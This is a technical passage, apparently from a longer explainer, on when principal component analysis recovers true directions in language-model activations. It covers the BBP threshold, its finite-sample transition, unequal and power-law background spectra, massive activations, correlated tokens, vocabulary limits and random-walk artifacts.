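The method becomes unreliable near the bulk edge. The slope falls to zero at the threshold, so a tiny change in λ produces a large change in θ. Nadler proves that the same problem occurs when the background variances are unequal, because the rate at which the estimated strength changes with λ becomes infinite at the edge. In the example, an eigenvalue of 2.255 would give θ = 0.55 and an alignment of 0.12. But the top eigenvalue of pure noise reaches 2.255 in roughly 2% of samples of this size, so noise alone could produce an estimated alignment of 0.12. The formula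 can't return a value below √c, so any noise eigenvalue above the edge appears to be a direction that passed the test.

If no eigenvalue lies beyond the edge, the equation has no real solution, and the pilot sample shows only that θ is below roughly √c. With 16,384 vectors, a direction could have almost 50% more variance than the background and still produce no outlier. The researcher then has to decide the smallest θ worth detecting and choose n to match.

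### Why real data has no sharp cut-off

In a finite sample, the outlier from a direction just above the threshold can be distinguished from noise only when it lies farther from the bulk edge than the largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates. Bloemendal, Knowles and colleagues (2014) use this argument in *On the principal components of sample covariance matrices* to show that the transition occurs over a range where θ/√c is within about min(d, n)^(−1/3) of 1.

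Bloemendal and Virág give a more exact scale for Gaussian data, (1/√n + 1/√d)^(2/3). The table applies it to three cases.

| d | n | Threshold √c | Approximate width of the transition, as a fraction of √c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 16,384 | 0.5 | ±8% |
| 4,096 | 400 | 3.2 | ±16% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | ±74% |

In the first case the transition runs from about θ = 0.46 to 0.54. For a direction with θ = 0.5, this corresponds to a range of roughly 14,000 to 19,000 vectors, so quoting the threshold as 16,384 overstates its precision. Halving the width of the transition requires eight times as many dimensions and eight times as many samples.

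The alignment changes gradually as well. Baron writes that below the critical sample size there is "absolutely no hope whatsoever" of learning about the true direction from PCA, which is correct for the limit. At finite size, Bloemendal and colleagues find that sample directions near the bulk edge lean slightly towards a true direction that is just too weak to produce an outlier. The average alignment is about

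(1 + θ)/(d(θ/√c − 1)²),

provided θ is outside the transition range. With d = 4,096, c = 0.25 and θ = 0.4, or 20% below the threshold, this is 0.009. That is 35 times what a random direction would have, but still far too small for the direction to be useful. At the threshold the alignment is of order d^(−1/3), or about 0.06 for d = 4,096. Several of the leading sample directions share this lean, so no single one of them stands out.

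Two samples of the same size can also give quite different alignments at the threshold. For a related model with complex Gaussian entries, Bao and Wang (2020) prove in *Eigenvector distribution in the critical regime of BBP transition* that the alignment multiplied by d^(1/3) stays random however large the matrix is. They expect the same for complex covariance matrices but leave the case of real-valued data open.

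Above the transition, the alignment formula becomes reliable again. According to Bloemendal and colleagues, its error is of order 1/√d, or about 0.016 for d = 4,096, when the direction is well separated from the bulk and from other true directions. At 10% above the threshold with c = 0.25, the formula gives an alignment of 0.12, with an error of order 0.05.

### Loss of tracking

Adding data can temporarily make the leading direction much less accurate. Nadler simulated data with d = 600 and θ = 4, for which the threshold is 37.5 vectors, and added vectors one at a time. The leading direction improved at first, as the theory predicts. At n = 77, about twice the threshold, it suddenly became nearly orthogonal to the true direction. Soon afterwards, its cosine with the true direction recovered to around 0.5. Nadler calls this "loss of tracking".

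The drop happened because the true direction's eigenvalue briefly fell below the largest noise eigenvalue. PCA sorts directions by eigenvalue, so the noise direction became the first component. This is unsurprising at n = 77, where the formulas give 14.7 for the true direction's eigenvalue and 14.4 for the bulk edge. The eigenvalue's standard deviation is about 0.6, which is larger than that gap.

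In a second simulation, Nadler fixed d = 200 and n = 50 and raised the noise level σ. The alignment declined smoothly until σ reached about 1.85 and then collapsed. That value is slightly below the limiting theory's threshold of 1.98, but well within the transition range for such a small sample.

Swaps are much less likely at the width of a language model. With d = 4,096 and θ = 0.5, twice the threshold is 32,768 vectors. The eigenvalue is then about 0.043 above the edge, or five of its standard deviations. PCA would almost always put the right direction first, even though its alignment is only 0.40.

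### Guarantees for a finite sample

The sample sizes above come from limits, but a researcher might prefer a bound that holds with a stated probability at a given d and n. Nadler proves one for a single direction when n is at most d. Ignoring small random terms, the bound requires θ > (1 + √c)² + c. When c = 1, θ must therefore exceed 5, compared with a threshold of 1. The bound is also loose. For θ = 20 and c = 1, it guarantees an alignment of about 0.73, while the limiting formula gives 0.95.

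Nadler's rule of thumb for the typical error when noise is low is that the sine of the angle is about √(c/θ). This works for strong directions but underestimates the error for weak ones. At θ = 0.5 and small c, the squared sine is three times the value this rule gives.

Later bounds cover several true directions at once. *SuperPCA* (Haas, Meier et al., 2026) points out that these bounds usually depend on the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, so they are loose when two directions have similar strengths. Some also need on the order of d² samples to be informative, which is about 17 million for d = 4,096.

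Haas and colleagues get around the gap problem by asking whether the true direction lies in the space spanned by the top few sample directions. Their bound has a short derivation. Let s be the share of the true direction's squared length that lies outside the top r sample directions, and let a be the sample variance along the true direction. That variance is a weighted average of the sample eigenvalues, so a ≤ (1 − s)λ₁ + sλᵣ₊₁, and therefore

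s ≤ (λ₁ − a)/(λ₁ − λᵣ₊₁).

For two directions with θ = 10 and θ = 9, and c = 1, the sample eigenvalues are near 12.1 and 11.1, the bulk edge is 4, and a is near 11 for the stronger direction. With r = 1 the bound is 1.1/0.99, which exceeds 1 and so gives no information. With r = 2 it is 1.1/8.1, so the plane of the first two components contains at least 86% of the stronger direction. In simulations with three true directions, Haas and colleagues also found that as the second direction's strength approached the first's, the leading component became a poor estimate of the strongest direction, but the plane of the top two components still contained it.

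The table of sample sizes therefore applies to individual components only when their strengths are well separated. Otherwise, it describes how well PCA recovers the space the components span.

### Very few or very many samples

The threshold still exists when d is much larger than n. In *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix*, Seo (2026) finds that when d grows like a power of n greater than one, outliers and partly aligned directions still appear once the true variance exceeds a multiple of √(d/n). But passing the threshold implies even less alignment than it does when d and n are similar. For a direction whose strength θ is well above √c, the alignment is roughly θ/(θ + c), so PCA recovers half of the direction only when θ is comparable to c, rather than √c.

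With 40 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, c is about 102 and the threshold is θ ≈ 10, or 0.25% of the total variance. A direction twice that strong has an alignment of only 0.12. An alignment of 0.9 requires θ ≈ 920, or 18% of the total variance. In *Limiting Laws for Divergent Spiked Eigenvalues and Largest Non-spiked Eigenvalue*, the corresponding condition for full recovery is that d/(nℓ) tends to zero, where ℓ is the direction's population eigenvalue. A small study can therefore recover a dominant direction accurately, but its estimate of a direction that only just produces an outlier will be mostly noise.

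At the other extreme, n is much larger than d. Sakuma and Valeau note that when d/n tends to zero, every direction of fixed strength is eventually above the threshold and there is no BBP transition. The sample covariance matrix then converges to the population covariance matrix, with an error of order √(d/n).

The threshold is θ = 0.1 with 100 independent vectors per dimension and 0.01 with 10,000. At 10,000 per dimension, a direction with θ = 0.5 would have an alignment above 0.999. In 4,096 dimensions, that requires 41 million independent vectors. Collecting that many activations from a large body of text is feasible, but far fewer of them would be independent. The threshold stops mattering in practice once √c is far below the weakest strength a researcher cares about, because PCA then recovers every direction of interest accurately unless another direction has nearly the same variance.

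## When the background variance is not equal in all directions

The formulas so far assume that the background has the same variance σ² in every direction, which is far from true of activations. In the middle layers of many language models, one component holds more than 90% of the variance, and the variances of the other components fall gradually without levelling off. The threshold can be generalised to unequal variances, but the general version behaves quite differently from θ = √c.

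### One component with most of the variance

Delisle and Tan (2026) collected 5 million activation vectors from the middle layer of each of ten open models processing Wikipedia articles for *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. The table shows the share of variance along the first principal component for eight of the models. Layers are numbered from zero.

| Model | Layer | d | Share of variance on first component |
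|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14 of 28 | 3,584 | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 6 of 12 | 768 | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 4,096 | 96.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12 of 24 | 2,048 | 96.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16 of 32 | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 6 of 12 | 768 | 93.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 26 | 2,304 | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 of 42 | 3,584 | 70.0% |

The cause is massive activations, unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. They can be almost independent of the text. Early layers produce them, and they create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention from other tokens regardless of their own content.

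A few extreme vectors can dominate the variance. Suppose a fraction p of the vectors lie at a distance L from the rest. They add p(1 − p)L² to the variance along the line joining the two groups. Delisle and Tan cut their texts to 128 tokens, so if only the first token of each text is extreme, p is about 1/128. The first component then accounts for 97% of the variance when L is about 65 times the typical length of the other (centred) vectors.

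In Llama-3.1-8B, the extreme vectors are mainly at the first position, and leaving that position out reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% after the same step, so dropping the first token does not always work. The share also depends on the layer. In a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, it was 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but 11% at the last layer.

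This first component is not spurious. A fresh sample would reproduce it almost exactly, and it passes any version of the BBP threshold. But it mostly separates a few special tokens from all the others, which is rarely what a researcher is looking for, and it distorts the usual summaries of a PCA:

- The participation ratio for Llama-3.1-8B can't exceed 1.07, however many dimensions the other 3% of the variance occupies.
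- The average of all the eigenvalues is 32 times the average without the first one. Anyone who used it as σ² would set the threshold 32 times too high, and smaller components would look like noise.
- A high share of variance explained can hide a poor description of everything else. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a small number of learned features. Those for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

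Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the first component and analyse what remains. Filtering out extreme vectors can also work. For a set of publicly released autoencoders for Qwen models, they discarded vectors much longer than the median, about 0.8% of the total. The ratio between the error outside the first component and the total error had been between 92 and 220, and it fell to about 1.03. By their formula for that ratio, the first component's share fell from about 99% to about 3%.

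### The rest of the spectrum

Removing the dominant component does not leave equal variances. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) computed covariance matrices of the last layer's vectors for the last token of each text, in the OLMo-2 and Pythia model families. The eigenvalues roughly followed a power law, with the j-th largest proportional to j^(−a) for some exponent a. If the variances were equal, a would be 0.

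The exponent changes during training. Li and colleagues found that variance first collapses onto a few directions, then spreads over many more, and later concentrates again. They saw the same sequence in intermediate layers.

In *From Geometry to Generalization*, Kim, Song and Yun (2026) report exponents for three models with d = 2,048. They ran each model on 20 million token positions from C4, a collection of web text, and grouped the final-layer vectors by the token that came next. They fitted a straight line through all 2,048 eigenvalues on logarithmic axes. For the covariance of the group averages, the exponents were 0.96 for OLMoE-1B-7B, 0.93 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.99 for AMUSE-720M. The OLMoE exponent stayed between 0.956 and 0.959 across six checkpoints from late in training.

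Within single groups the exponents varied more, with maxima of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.40 for the three models. Some of that steepness probably comes from sampling. Kim and colleagues required at least 8,192 vectors per group for two of the models, which is four per dimension. At that ratio, by the Marchenko–Pastur law, sampling would spread out the eigenvalues of even a flat population spectrum enough for the same straight-line fit to give an exponent of about 0.45. Neither set of exponents describes the pooled covariance that PCA of all the positions would use, because that covariance combines the variation within groups and between them. The group averages alone still make a large contribution to its inequality across directions.

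A network's activations can have a power-law spectrum even if the network has learned nothing. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, prove that when Gaussian data with a power-law spectrum passes through a layer of random weights and a polynomial activation function, the output has the same exponent, apart from logarithmic corrections. They also measured the spectra of small images passed through three kinds of network, both untrained and trained, and found that every layer was close to a power law. The images had an exponent of 1.35, the layers of an untrained ResNet-20 had exponents between 1.13 and 1.34, and the last layer of the trained one had an exponent of 1.40. The uneven background therefore comes partly from the data, and researchers can expect it even in a random network.

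### The threshold for an unequal background

Bai and Yao (2008), in *Limit Theorems for Sample Eigenvalues in a Generalized Spiked Population Model*, work out what happens when the background variances follow any fixed distribution. Call them λ₁, λ₂, … and let α be the population eigenvalue of the direction of interest. If that direction produces an outlier, the outlier tends to

ψ(α) = α + (α/n) Σ λⱼ/(α − λⱼ),

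where the sum runs over the background directions. As in the equal-variance case, the direction produces an outlier only where this curve slopes upwards. The slope is

ψ′(α) = 1 − (1/n) Σ λⱼ²/(α − λⱼ)²,

so the condition is

n > Σ λⱼ²/(α − λⱼ)².

If every λⱼ equals σ², each of the d terms is σ⁴/(α − σ²)², which is 1/θ². The condition becomes n > d/θ², or equivalently α > σ²(1 + √c), the ordinary BBP threshold.

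Each background direction adds a term to the required number of samples. A direction with a tenth of the candidate's variance adds about 0.01, one with half adds 1, and one with 90% adds 81. A few background directions with variance just below α can therefore matter more than thousands of weak ones. Each term grows at an increasing rate as λⱼ approaches α, so spreading out the background variances while keeping their average fixed always raises the requirement for a direction whose variance is above all of them.

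The alignment formula also generalises. Nadler's arrowhead derivation assumes equal variances only when it inserts the Marchenko–Pastur law, so its earlier steps still hold. They give an alignment of αψ′(α)/ψ(α), which is again the slope multiplied by the ratio of population to sample eigenvalue. *Asymptotic joint distribution of extreme eigenvalues and trace of large sample covariance* (Li, Han and Yao, 2019) proves that the outlier's fluctuations also keep their earlier form. For real Gaussian data, the outlier's standard deviation is about α√(2ψ′(α)/n).

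### A background with two levels

Suppose half the background directions have variance 1.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is 1, so a researcher who assumed equal variances would take σ² = 1. Let c = 0.25, or four vectors per dimension. The true threshold solves

0.25 × ½ × [1.9²/(α − 1.9)² + 0.1²/(α − 0.1)²] = 1,

which gives α ≈ 2.57. Putting this into ψ gives the bulk edge.

| | Equal variances assumed | Actual two-level background |
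|---|---|---|
| Population threshold | 1.5 | 2.57 |
| Bulk edge for sample eigenvalues | 2.25 | 3.49 |

The background alone produces sample eigenvalues throughout the range from 2.25 to 3.49, and all of them would look like outliers against the standard edge. In the limiting distribution, about 16% of all eigenvalues fall in this range, which gives roughly 650 false outliers when d = 4,096. The corresponding sample directions lie mostly in the high-variance half of the space, so they carry some information. But, as with spikes of equal strength, the particular axes that PCA picks within that half are arbitrary.

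The error also affects planned sample sizes. Under the standard condition, a direction with α = 2.2 has θ = 1.2 and needs about 2,800 vectors when d = 4,096, but the general condition requires about 82,000. The standard formula also overestimates alignment for directions well above the true threshold. For α = 3.5 and c = 0.25, it predicts an alignment of 0.87, but the correct value is 0.71.

Bai and Yao simulate a background with variances of 1, 4 and 10, using 200 directions at each level and 2,000 samples. The main part of the bulk reaches up to 18.0. They add directions with variances of 15, 6, 2 and 0.5. Variance 15 produces outliers near 18.65. Variance 2 produces outliers near 1.55, in a gap between two parts of the bulk, so outliers need not be at the top of the spectrum. Variance 6 produces none, even though no background direction has a variance near 6. By the formula, it would need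 2,058 samples to produce outliers, slightly more than the 2,000 used.

In *Sharp detection in PCA under correlations* (2016), Dobriban warns that tests assuming equal variances can lead to false discoveries for this reason. Dobriban also finds that tests combining all the eigenvalues can sometimes detect the presence of a component too weak to produce an outlier, and that they can have much more power when the background variances are widely spread than when they are equal. However, these tests use only eigenvalues, so they don't reveal the component's direction, and they need the background's spectrum as an input.

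Nobody knows the λⱼ for a real network, but the arrowhead equation offers a way round this when an outlier is clearly separated. Let s be the outlier and μⱼ the sample eigenvalues in the bulk. Then

α ≈ s/(1 + q), where q = (1/n) Σ μⱼ/(s − μⱼ),

and the alignment is approximately

1 / (1 + (α/n) Σ μⱼ/(s − μⱼ)²).

Both sums use only measured numbers, and they reproduce the earlier formulas when the variance is equal in all directions. But computing them requires first deciding which eigenvalues belong to the bulk, and a power-law spectrum gives no basis for that decision.

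### No line between bulk and outliers

The ordinary threshold depends on the ratio of each eigenvalue to the average noise variance, so the noise eigenvalues must be nearly equal in relative terms. In *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) apply this threshold to token embeddings with a power-law spectrum by treating everything after a cut-off rank r as noise of equal variance. They argue that the eigenvalues after rank r all approach their average as d grows. This is true only in absolute terms, because the average itself shrinks like 1/d.

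For example, if the eigenvalues are 1/j² with d = 1,000 and r = 10, the 11th is 87 times the average of those after the 10th. With c = 1, the threshold is twice that average, and 62 of the supposed noise directions have eigenvalues above it.

Re-estimating the noise level after removing the directions that pass doesn't help either. Suppose the eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent 1 (λⱼ = 1/j), close to what Kim and colleagues measured, with d = 4,096 and ten vectors per dimension. If σ² is the average of all the eigenvalues, the first 349 directions pass the ordinary threshold. Removing those 349 lowers the average, and then more than 1,100 pass. Further rounds keep adding directions well into the thousands, so the number of "real" components depends on when the researcher stops.

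The directions in the tail also carry information the model uses. Li and colleagues removed the ten leading principal directions from the last-layer vectors of OLMo-2-7B and tested it on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only the ten leading directions, accuracy was 15.5%, and when they kept only the leading 50, it was 30.8%. Guessing among SciQ's four options would give 25%.

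### How many directions a sample can resolve

For a power-law spectrum, it makes more sense to ask how well PCA estimates each direction in turn. A classical approximation answers this when the error is small. Use the true principal directions as coordinates. As in the arrowhead matrix, any two of them, j and k, have a chance covariance in the sample, here with variance λⱼλₖ/n for independent Gaussian vectors. To first order, this chance covariance tilts the k-th sample direction towards the j-th true one by an amount equal to the covariance divided by λₖ − λⱼ. Squaring the tilts and adding them up gives the expected loss of alignment:

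1 − alignment ≈ (1/n) Σ λⱼλₖ/(λₖ − λⱼ)², summed over all j ≠ k.

For λⱼ = 1/j, each term simplifies to jk/(j − k)². Writing j as k + (j − k) splits the sum into two parts:

k² Σ 1/(j − k)² + k Σ 1/(j − k).

The terms 1/(j − k)² add up to nearly π²/6 on each side of k, so the first part is about 3.3k². The second part is about k ln(d/k), which is small by comparison except for the first few directions. For the k-th direction, n must therefore be well above 3.3k². At n = 33k², the loss is about 0.1. A steeper spectrum has larger relative gaps between eigenvalues, and for exponent a the requirement becomes roughly 3.3k²/a².

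The table gives the number of independent vectors needed for an alignment of 0.9 when d = 4,096. The last column treats the first k directions as a group and gives the number needed for the span of the first k sample directions to contain, on average, 90% of each of the first k true directions.

| k | Direction k alone | First k directions as a group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 105 |
| 10 | 3,800 | 680 |
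| 100 | 332,000 | 7,300 |
| 1,000 | 33 million | 83,000 |

With one vector per dimension, PCA estimates about the first ten directions to this accuracy. With ten vectors per dimension it manages about 34.

Estimating the group takes far fewer samples because most of the error in a single direction comes from mixing with its close neighbours. The variances of the 100th and 101st directions differ by only 1%, so even a small chance covariance rotates one towards the other. For large k, the two immediate neighbours account for about 61% of the error in the kth direction, and the three nearest on each side account for 83%. When PCA mixes the 50th direction with the 51st, both components are wrong, but the span of the first 100 is unaffected. Only mixing between directions inside the group and directions outside it changes that span.

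*Perturbation bounds for eigenspaces under a relative gap condition* (2018) gives rigorous finite-sample bounds for groups of directions. When the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank, the eigenvalue terms in its result are of order k log k and k² log k. In the example above, the group's total error also grows like k² log k, or k log k per direction.

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, studied the same effect for a neuroscience problem. They kept a fixed set of stimuli and sampled the neurons, so the number of stimuli corresponds to d and the number of neurons to n. Their theory uses all the population eigenvalues and does not require dividing them into bulk and outliers. They tested it on activations from ResNet18, an image classifier, and the predicted alignments of the first few directions closely matched the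 measured ones. For a simulated power law with exponent 1.2, only the leading sample directions stayed close to single true directions. Adding neurons increased the number of such directions, but adding stimuli made little difference. This agrees with the 3.3k² estimate, which does not contain d.

The same formula shows that a massive first component adds little error to the estimates of the others. Its term in the sum for direction k is about λₖ/λ₁, which is tiny when λ₁ is enormous. Standard error bounds such as the Davis–Kahan theorem don't reflect this, because they compare the gap between eigenvalues with the largest error in any direction of the covariance matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first component has about 128,000 times the average variance of the rest. Even with a million independent Gaussian vectors, the error in that variance would be about 180 times the average background variance,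 so the bound would be uninformative for ordinary directions. *Relative perturbation bounds with applications to empirical covariance operators* (2018) develops bounds based on errors relative to the eigenvalues involved, which suit activations much better.

### What survives of the BBP threshold

If we treat every other direction as background, the generalised threshold for the k-th direction of a power law is n > Σ λⱼ²/(λₖ − λⱼ)². For λⱼ = 1/j, each term is k²/(j − k)², and the sum is again about 3.3k². This goes beyond the assumptions of Bai and Yao's theorem, which requires a few directions clearly separated from a background, but the result matches the sample size at which the classical approximation puts the loss of alignment at 1. So there is still a critical sample size below which a sample direction carries little information about its true counterpart. That size now depends mainly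 on how close the neighbouring eigenvalues are, and much less on how far the eigenvalue is above an average noise level.

The generalised threshold can require hundreds of times as many vectors as the ordinary one. Suppose a concept adds a new direction to the 1/j spectrum with d = 4,096, and its total variance falls halfway between those of the 50th and 51st existing directions. This is about nine times the average variance, so the ordinary threshold would require only 62 vectors. The generalised threshold requires about 25,000, because the new direction has a close neighbour on each side. With 4,096 vectors, no single component would match the concept, but by the classical approximation, the span of the first 100 components would contain about 93% of its direction. A researcher who already had a candidate vector for the concept could therefore still find most of it in that span.

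## When the samples are not independent

The sample sizes so far count independent vectors, but token vectors are not independent. Tokens from one document share its topic, language and style. Prompts that follow one template share their wording, and a fixed opening produces the same vectors every time. Tokens at the same position in different texts share whatever the model computes about position. All texts also draw on the same vocabulary. A million token vectors may therefore be equivalent to far fewer than a million independent samples. Some kinds of dependence also create outlier eigenvalues even when no direction in the population is special.

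### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would give the same estimation error as the dependent ones. In the simplest case, every vector appears exactly m times. The sample covariance is then the same as for the n/m distinct vectors, so the effective sample size is n/m. For example, running the same 1,000 prompts ten times gives 10,000 vectors but an effective sample size of 1,000.

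Successive tokens are usually similar rather than identical. Suppose that, along every direction, values one token apart have correlation ρ and values k tokens apart have correlation ρᵏ. Noise misleads PCA through chance covariances between directions that are uncorrelated in the population, such as the bⱼ in the arrowhead matrix. Each chance covariance is an average of n products, one per token. For independent tokens, its variance is proportional to 1/n. Here, products k tokens apart have correlation ρ²ᵏ, because both factors are correlated, and this multiplies the variance by

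1 + 2(ρ² + ρ⁴ + ρ⁶ + …) = (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²).

The effective sample size is therefore about n(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²). A correlation of 0.8 cuts n by a factor of 4.6, and a correlation of 0.95 cuts it by 19.5. The more familiar formula, n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), is for estimating an average and would give a factor of 9 at ρ = 0.8.

In *Eigenvalue density of empirical covariance matrix for correlated samples*, Burda, Jurkiewicz and Wacław derive the same factor and extend it to any pattern of correlation. Their effective sample size is the participation ratio of the n × n matrix of correlations between samples. Assuming a correlation time of ten days, they calculated the spectrum for 18 Polish stocks over 255 days. It followed the same trends as the spectrum for a tenth as much uncorrelated data.

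This is only an approximation, because it matches the second moment of the eigenvalues and not the whole distribution. It requires 2cρ/(1 − ρ²) to be much smaller than 1. (In the stock example, that quantity is 0.70, which is not very small.) Burda and colleagues also give an exact formula for correlations that decay as ρᵏ. Inserting the population eigenvalue 1 + θ and finding where the slope is zero gives the exact threshold as the solution of

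θ³ = a√(θ² + b²) + b², where a = c(1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²) and b = 2cρ/(1 − ρ²).

When b is negligible, this reduces to θ = √a, the threshold for the effective sample size. The table compares the two thresholds for ρ = 0.8.

| Tokens per dimension, n/d | Threshold for independent tokens | Threshold from effective sample size | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
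| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.067 | 0.070 |

The approximation is good with 100 or more tokens per dimension but much too optimistic with four, where pure noise produces sample eigenvalues up to 5.0, compared with 2.25 for independent tokens. *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) makes a similar substitution in a different estimation problem, calls it "naive but effective", and leaves the exact correction open.

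Dependence also makes data look lower-dimensional. *Deformation of Marchenko-Pastur distribution for the correlated time series* (2023) shows that the average eigenvalue stays at 1 while the average squared eigenvalue grows with the correlation. With four tokens per dimension and ρ = 0.8, data that fill all 4,096 dimensions have a sample participation ratio of about 1,900, compared with about 3,300 if the tokens were independent.

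The full theory uses separable covariance models, which have one matrix for the covariances between coordinates and another for the correlations between samples. These models assume that samples are correlated in the same way along every direction. Activations probably violate this assumption, because their component along a topic direction should change more slowly from token to token than their component along a part-of-speech direction. Burda, Jurkiewicz and Wacław mention such cases in *Spectral Moments of Correlated Wishart Matrices* but do not analyze them. A single effective sample size will overstate the data available for slowly changing components and understate it for quickly changing ones.

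*Spiked separable covariance matrices and principal components* (2019) allows spikes in either matrix, so an outlier can come from the samples rather than the coordinates, for example when tokens are grouped into documents. Suppose there are 16 documents of 1,024 tokens each in 4,096 dimensions, with equal variance in every direction and a correlation of 0.1 between any two tokens of the same document. The bulk edge would be 2.25 for independent tokens and about 7.2 using the effective sample size, but 15 eigenvalues lie between roughly 24 and 30. (Centring removes a sixteenth.) The corresponding directions describe how the documents' averages differ, and 16 new documents would give 15 unrelated directions. A random split of the tokens would reproduce the original directions in both halves, but a split by document would not.

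### The vocabulary sets a minimum threshold

Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, studies the effect of a shared vocabulary and finds a limit that more text cannot remove. The model has three parts:

- An embedding table holds one vector of length d for each of V tokens. Half the vectors are +μ plus noise and half are −μ plus noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The direction of μ is the one to recover.
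- Each sequence has T positions. Each position gets a sign, and then a random token from the half of the table with that sign. Signs at different positions may be correlated.
- A weighted average turns each sequence into one vector, with the same weights for every sequence. PCA uses n of these averages.

The table stays the same however many sequences there are. By Seddik's calculation, the covariance for unlimited text is

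α‖μ‖²uuᵀ + κ(1/V) Σ zᵥzᵥᵀ,

where u is the direction of μ, zᵥ is the noise in the vector for token v, and κ is the sum of the squared weights. The factor α measures how much of the signal survives the averaging. The second term has the form of a sample covariance for V noise vectors, so its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law with the ratio δ = d/V in place of d/n. Unlimited text therefore still leaves the noise of a sample of size V.

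A finite number of sequences adds a second source of noise. The bulk then follows the law for a product of two independent noise matrices, which is wider than the Marchenko–Pastur law. Seddik simulated d = 500, V = 800 and n = 1,000. At these sizes the upper edge is about 4.7κ, whereas the Marchenko–Pastur law for 1,000 samples gives 2.9κ.

There are two thresholds, one for each layer. Both depend on the signal-to-noise ratio α‖μ‖²/κ, which Seddik calls ρ (it is not a correlation). For unlimited text, the true direction produces an outlier only if

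ρ > δ + √δ.

Above this value, the top direction's alignment with the true one is 1 − δ/(ρ − δ)². With a finite number of sequences, the outlier must also exceed the sampling noise. The final alignment is then the product of a vocabulary factor and a sample factor.

GPT-2 has V = 50,257 and d = 768, so δ is 0.0153 and the first threshold is 0.139. The table shows how Seddik's two conditions combine at this size.

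| Sequences, n | Ordinary threshold √(d/n) | Threshold with GPT-2's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 7,680 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 76,800 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 768,000 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.14 |

The vocabulary makes little difference up to about ten sequences per dimension. Beyond a thousand, more text brings almost no improvement because new sequences reuse the same 50,257 vectors, and only a larger vocabulary would provide new noise to average over.

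Below the first threshold, the top direction can be reproducible and still be unrelated to μ. With enough text, two separate samples from the same network would agree on it, because they share the embedding table.

The alignment rises continuously from zero at the first threshold, although Seddik writes that it "jumps from 0 to a positive value" there. In the paper's own formula, the term δ/(ρ − δ)² equals 1 at ρ = δ + √δ, which makes the alignment zero, as Seddik also notes in the appendix. The rise is steep, and for GPT-2 the alignment reaches 0.16 at ρ = 0.15.

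The threshold is also slightly too high in the simplest case. If every sequence is a single token and the text is unlimited, all V table entries have equal weight. The covariance is then that of V samples from the ordinary spiked model, whose threshold is √δ. Seddik's covariance formula omits a cross term, the chance correlation between the tokens' signs and their noise vectors, which does not vanish when d and V grow in proportion. For GPT-2 the correction is small, lowering the limit for single tokens from 0.139 to 0.124.

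Averaging over tokens helps only when the tokens share the signal. If the signs at different positions are independent, averaging reduces signal and noise equally, and α/κ stays at 1. If instead the first three of ten positions always share a sign and the others are independent, α/κ is 1.6 with equal weights, 2.3 with the weights of a simplified attention mechanism that favours early tokens, and 3 with the best possible weights. The squared length of μ that PCA needs falls by the same factor.

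The model draws tokens uniformly within each half of the table, but in real text a few tokens are very common. If the k-th most common token had a frequency proportional to 1/k, the participation-ratio formula would give GPT-2's table an effective size of only about 80 tokens, which is far outside the range where the formula is accurate. The most common tokens would probably also produce outliers of their own. The model describes embeddings, which depend only on the token. Vectors in later layers also depend on the preceding text, so there are many more distinct vectors and the limit should be weaker.

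Seddik also found roughly 10 to 30 outliers in GPT-2's real embedding table, above a bulk that closely matched theory. But the theoretical curve used a covariance estimated from the same table, so the close match is not strong evidence for the model.

### Smooth curves from random walks

Correlation that fades within a few tokens widens the bulk. If it lasts as long as the data, it creates a few very large components. The standard example is a random walk, in which each vector is the previous one plus an independent random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) prove in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that when a long walk has many more dimensions than steps, the k-th component explains a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component explains 61%, the second 15%, and the first 12 together 95%.

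The projections of the walk are also smooth. Along the k-th component, the walk follows a cosine with k half-periods, so it moves from one end of the first component to the other, and goes out and back along the second. A plot of the first two components is therefore an arch, which makes the walk look like an orderly process with a beginning, middle and end. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the projections closely matched the predicted curves in a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

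The curves arise because independent steps are nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. The inner product of the positions at times s and t then depends only on the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. So all such walks have almost the same table of inner products, which determines the shape of every projection. Only the directions differ from walk to walk. The participation-ratio formula gives a random walk an effective sample size of 2.5, however many steps it has.

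The residual stream could produce such curves, because each layer adds an update to it. Even if the updates in a 32-layer model were unrelated to one another and equal in size, PCA of one token's vectors across the layers would find one component that changes steadily with depth and another that reverses direction near the middle. A researcher might interpret these as a gradual computation and a special stage halfway through. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to a different path, that of a network's weights during training. They found that the variances for ResNet-50, an image classifier, resembled those of a random walk with drift.

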